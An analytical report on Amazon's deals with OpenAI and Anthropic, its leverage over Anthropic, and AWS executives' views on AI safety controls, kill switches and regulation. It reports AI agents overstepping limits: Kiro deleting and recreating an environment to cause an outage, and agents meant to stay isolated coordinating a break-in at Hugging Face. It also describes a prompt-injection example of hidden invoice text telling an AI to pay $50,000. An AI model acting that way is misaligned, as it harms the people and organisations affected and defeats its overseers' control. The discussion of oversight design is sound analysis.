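OpenAI signed its first large contract with AWS in November 2025, for $38 billion over seven years. The February 2026 deal added a $100 billion spending commitment and a $50 billion investment by Amazon, according to a GeekWire article reposted by PixelMind AI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $248 billion of signed contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, which matches the $38 billion contract plus the $100 billion commitment.

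It is harder to tell how firm OpenAI's promise is. Anthropic had to explain its contracts to investors when it went public, but OpenAI has not filed a similar disclosure, and most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. A headline figure of $100 billion could be a minimum that OpenAI must pay, like Anthropic's, or an amount it can reduce.

Bedrock added its first OpenAI models, two open-weight ones, in August 2025. At re:Invent on 1 December 2026, Garman announced that Bedrock would also offer GPT-6 Cyber, as the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch reported in *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ* (2026).

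The commercial argument for backing both rivals is that customers want both. Jassy told investors in October that he expected six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, according to 鲍's Chinese report on the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. He also expected most companies to use several, sometimes within one application. If he is right, a cloud provider that sold only one developer's models would lose business. Investing in both also protects Amazon if either falls behind.

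But Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same chips. Jassy said on the same call that customers take AWS's new capacity almost as soon as it is installed. When there isn't enough for everyone, someone at AWS has to decide who waits, and Amazon has pledged more money to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that cloud providers might favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". It also warned that these providers could use what they learn about its operations to compete with it.

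AWS has good reasons to treat both Anthropic and OpenAI fairly. It earns the promised revenue only when it delivers the capacity, and a developer that thought it was being treated unfairly could move future work to Google or Microsoft. These incentives would protect Anthropic against outright neglect, but probably not against small delays that it couldn't prove were deliberate.

### Can AWS influence how Anthropic trains or releases models?

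Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it almost no formal power. Its class of shares carries no votes except where the law requires them, so Amazon can't elect directors however many shares it owns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board, and that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

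A larger stake wouldn't give Amazon votes. Its agreement with Anthropic stops it from converting notes into shares beyond a 12% ownership cap, which is presumably based on a broader count of shares than the 14.6% in the prospectus. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to at the listing. Converting every note would give it 23.6% of Anthropic. The shares generally gain votes only if Amazon sells them to an unconnected buyer.

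Computing power gives AWS more practical leverage. If AWS delivered late, Anthropic might have to delay a model, and part of Amazon's financing would arrive late too. But Anthropic has other suppliers. It has committed $895 billion to compute and infrastructure, of which about 12%, or $110 billion, is for Amazon, less than the $121 billion minimum it owes Google. It is also arranging data centres of its own, with rent of about $125 billion over five years. Anthropic still calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" for its most important work. AWS would also suffer if the relationship broke down, because Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19% of the future business that AWS has under contract.

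AWS is unlikely to have a secret right to veto Anthropic's training runs or releases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had published its financing agreements with AWS but blacked out many commercial details, such as the amounts of capacity that trigger the release of Amazon's money. US rules allow a company to hide such details only if they are confidential and not material, meaning not important to investors, and a veto would be very hard to call unimportant. However, Anthropic could have made informal promises that it didn't have to publish.

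AWS's control of distribution matters most after Anthropic has finished a model. AWS sees what customers pay on Bedrock, and it could promote Amazon's own models there or be slow to add a new version of Claude. Anthropic could still sell that version directly and through Google and Microsoft, and it seems to be relying less on the cloud marketplaces. These marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 but 44% over the first nine months, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. A late release on Bedrock would also hurt AWS's own products, because Kiro and Quick both use Claude.

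## What have AWS leaders said about AI risk and regulation, and does their argument hold?

In a blog post on 23 November 2026, Matt Garman argued that companies should make AI safe by building dependable controls around their systems, and should treat a kill switch, which shuts a system down in an emergency, as a last resort. He is largely right about the mistakes agents make in ordinary business use, because many of these come from giving an agent too much access. His argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse and for dangers that arise while a developer is training or testing a model. On regulation, Amazon's record since 2023 consists mostly of voluntary promises, and its chief security officer has urged governments to take a hands-off approach.

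### Controls first, kill switch last

Garman wrote that trust comes from engineering systems so that "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*). This is a natural view for a cloud company. AWS runs its customers' programs without knowing what they do, so it can't rely on them being safe. It puts barriers around each program that have to work whether the program is harmless, faulty or malicious. Garman said the same principle "applies directly to AI".

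He made three recommendations. An agent should have no permissions that the person operating it lacks. Developers should stress-test their controls, because AI models sometimes act in unexpected ways. They should also monitor their models continuously and stop them from going outside set limits.

Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which no driver uses as the main protection. Few people who want kill switches would disagree. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described kill switches as a possible "last line of defense" and reported that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. That doubt is a good reason not to depend on a kill switch, but a system that could evade one might also evade the controls Garman prefers. His comparison also doesn't show that kill switches should be optional,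 since car-safety rules in the US and Europe require a parking brake as well as the main brakes.

Garman also warned that "hype" about AI safety can distract leaders from building better software. In Bensinger's paraphrase, that work "might include halting production of new models", even though other developers release theirs without proper testing. The wording is ambiguous, but it most likely means that a developer should be willing to stop on its own when it can't make a model safe, not that the whole industry should stop. Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that Garman also wanted companies to be bold in deploying AI, and reads the post as an attempt to play down fears.

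### The permission rule in practice

Suppose a clerk is allowed to read suppliers' invoices and approve payments of up to $5,000, and asks an agent to handle the day's invoices. Under Garman's rule, the agent can approve $5,000 at most. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling any AI that reads it to pay $50,000. If the text fools the agent into requesting that payment, the payment system checks the agent's permissions and rejects the request. This check happens outside the model, so it works even when the model has made a bad decision.

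But the agent could still pay a false invoice for $4,900. It could pay hundreds of them in the time a clerk takes to pay one, so a limit that is safe for a person may be too loose for an agent. Garman allowed for this when he added that agents should often have "significantly more constrained permissions" than their operators. The company in the example could let the agent prepare payments and have the clerk send them.

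AWS sells tools for this kind of control. Its identity service, which long predates its agent products, sets permissions for people and programs, and AgentCore helps companies manage and monitor agents. Greenlight, which is still in preview, lets companies write plain-language rules that agents can't change, as Faisal (2026) explained in *AWS re:Invent*. Plain language makes the rules easier to write, but it can be misunderstood. A rule against "large payments", for example, needs a figure before software can enforce it reliably.

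### Lessons from Amazon's own outages

AWS had a failure of this kind itself in December 2025, when an outage hit Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their AWS spending. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make changes with minimal oversight, and that Kiro caused the outage when it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

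Amazon published a reply titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". The company blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

If Amazon's account is right, the outage supports Garman's view that permissions matter, but it also shows that his minimum rule isn't enough. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, which the rule allows, and the engineer's permissions were too broad. Only a tighter limit on the agent would have prevented the deletion. Amazon's comparison with other tools is incomplete, because an ordinary tool with the same access would have deleted the environment only if an engineer had told it to.

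Amazon published a second correction on 11 March 2026, this time about incidents on its shopping site. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* noted the correction with some scorn. Dave Treadwell, who had not yet moved to AWS, had reportedly told the site's staff that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon had not officially confirmed what caused the incidents.

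Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, said that people who approve or reject one agent action after another quickly get worse at it. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compared them with nurses in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but becomes less careful after weeks of false alarms, and eventually someone misses a real emergency.

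This supports Garman's preference for controls that don't depend on someone paying attention. It fits less well with the advice of Werner Vogels, Amazon's long-time chief technology officer, who said people must keep the final judgement, according to 钛媒体's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*. Companies could follow both men by requiring human approval for a few important decisions and using permissions to control the rest. But people also write the permissions, and they can become careless about those too, because the easiest fix when an agent keeps running into a limit is to loosen it.

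### What permissions can't prevent

An agent can also do damage with access it needs. Anoop Deoras, an AWS scientist, told Fortune (2026) that agents that reason for too long without checking their environment form false beliefs about it and issue commands based on them. An agent that deletes old records needs permission to delete records, so it can delete the wrong ones. Stress tests might reveal the problem beforehand, but monitoring may detect it only after the records are deleted.

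Garman's rule also does not stop an operator who intends harm, because it only prevents an agent from doing more than its operator is allowed to do. Criminals who run a capable model on their own computers can give it any permissions they like there, so the victim has to rely on other defences.

Events in 2026 also cast doubt on how well developers can contain their own agents. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July, agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is one of the world's leading developers, and its barriers still failed, though Garman could reply that better-engineered ones might have held. More capable agents will be better at finding gaps that engineers have missed, so control "regardless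 of what's running inside" will become harder to guarantee. Limits on each agent can also fail to prevent what hundreds of them do together.

The break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests, so no customer's controls could have prevented it. Garman's principle also covers AI laboratories, which he told to monitor their models and keep them within limits. But it leaves each laboratory to decide how carefully to do this, and outsiders may be harmed if a laboratory does it badly. A company has a strong reason to stop an agent from deleting the company's own database, but less reason to pay for controls that protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. This difference in incentives is a common argument for regulation.

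Controls around a model also don't change what it learns in training. Amazon's AGI organisation works separately on making the model itself safer. In the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*, Rahul Gupta, who leads the organisation's work on responsible AI, described a process that covers pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), later training and evaluation.

This earlier work matters especially for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model. Users can run it outside AWS, without Greenlight or Amazon's other recommended controls, and Amazon can't recall downloaded copies or switch them off. Its safety therefore depends on what Amazon did before release and on the precautions each user takes.

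### Jassy's reported warning about Claude

Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior US officials in June 2026. Samaa TV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to obtain information that might help in cyberattacks.

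The government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. It said the method that worried officials had found only "minor" flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. Amazon didn't confirm that Jassy had spoken to officials, but said governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

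If the reports are accurate, Jassy was worried about how a model could help an attacker, which the permission rule doesn't address. The government's response was also much closer to an emergency brake than to better engineering. It isn't clear that Jassy asked for that response. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells Claude, so it had little immediate commercial interest in a shutdown.

Garman's argument, by contrast, fits AWS's commercial interests well. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) described AWS as betting that stronger safeguards and lower prices would win over businesses while Microsoft and Google close the gap. AWS can sell better controls as a response to AI risk, but it could lose some of its biggest orders for computing power if the response is to train fewer large models. The permission rule is still good advice, but this interest is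 a reason to be careful when Garman suggests that worries about AI safety are a distraction.

### Testing without a slowdown

Two months before Garman's post, Amazon had declined to join a call for AI companies to develop the technology more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the call in a long essay published on 12 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, as 李 (2026) reported in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta said each company should assess and control its own risks, and President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax".

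An Amazon spokesperson responded on 17 September that the company did not see "a choice between progress and safety". Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon wanted developers to release models only after full testing, but did not ask for a slowdown. In the fuller text in IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), Amazon also said that there would be risks if the industry didn't act collectively, and that it expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections.

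Amazon and Amodei both wanted developers to establish that a model was safe before the public could use it, and thorough testing takes time. They differed over what developers could do before release. According to IT之家, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow frontier development moderately so that they could assess its safety. Amazon's standard would let a developer train stronger models as fast as it liked and use them internally, provided it tested them before release.

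The statement also left unsolved the hardest problem, which is how to deal with a developer that releases a model early if safety depends on every developer acting together. Amazon mentioned governments but didn't propose a rule, a penalty or a test that every model must pass.

### From voluntary commitments to a safety framework

Adam Selipsky represented Amazon at the White House in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to have their systems tested by their own staff and by outside experts before release. Amazon's September 2026 call for testing therefore repeated a promise it had made three years earlier. The 2023 commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

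Swami Sivasubramanian's seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee also gave AWS a voice in Washington, but the committee made its recommendations collectively, so they don't show his own views.

In October 2024 David Zapolsky, Amazon's head of global public policy, called for governments and companies to agree on responsible AI measures across borders. Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Calls for Global Alignment on Responsible AI Policies* reported that he believed this would help American innovation in the long term. Amazon also takes part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, according to Amazon's *Our approach*.

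Amazon's most specific promise is in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025. The framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", levels of ability at which a model could cause significant public harm if someone misused it. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Amazon tests each advanced model before deployment. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon promises not to deploy it publicly without "appropriate risk mitigation measures". Amazon says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report on its safety practices, that it applies these thresholds to its Nova models.

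The framework goes further than Garman's post because it covers what a model can do, whatever permissions a customer gives it. However, its central promise concerns public deployment, so it offers less protection against accidents during training or internal use. Amazon also decides which measures are appropriate and can revise the framework, which it calls a "living document".

Amazon has been less supportive of rules that others would enforce. ARPU's *Amazon's Security Chief Is Wary of AI Safety Rules* reported that the company's chief security officer, like leaders at Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that government intervention could slow progress and let China take the lead. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff campaign group that opposes much of Amazon's AI strategy, wrote in an open letter that Amazon had lobbied alongside Meta, Microsoft and Google for a ten-year ban on state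 AI regulation.

Supporting international alignment while opposing state rules can be consistent, because a company that sells the same services everywhere saves money by following one set of rules. But blocking state laws before Congress has passed a national one would leave companies with few binding obligations. Garman's November recommendations wouldn't add any, because they are advice to companies, and they leave open whether the law should require a kill switch.

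### Junior staff and layoffs

Garman has been blunter about jobs, saying in August 2025 that replacing junior employees with AI was one of the dumbest things he had ever heard. He argued that junior staff cost relatively little and use AI tools readily, and that a company that stops hiring them will have nobody with experience in ten years. He made a similar case in June 2026 in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. The 11,000 includes junior employees as well as interns.

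Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. These cuts don't directly contradict Garman, who was defending junior jobs and never promised that Amazon's total workforce would stay the same. But the 11,000 figure counts only people joining, many of them for a summer, so it doesn't show whether Amazon will have more or fewer junior employees after departures.
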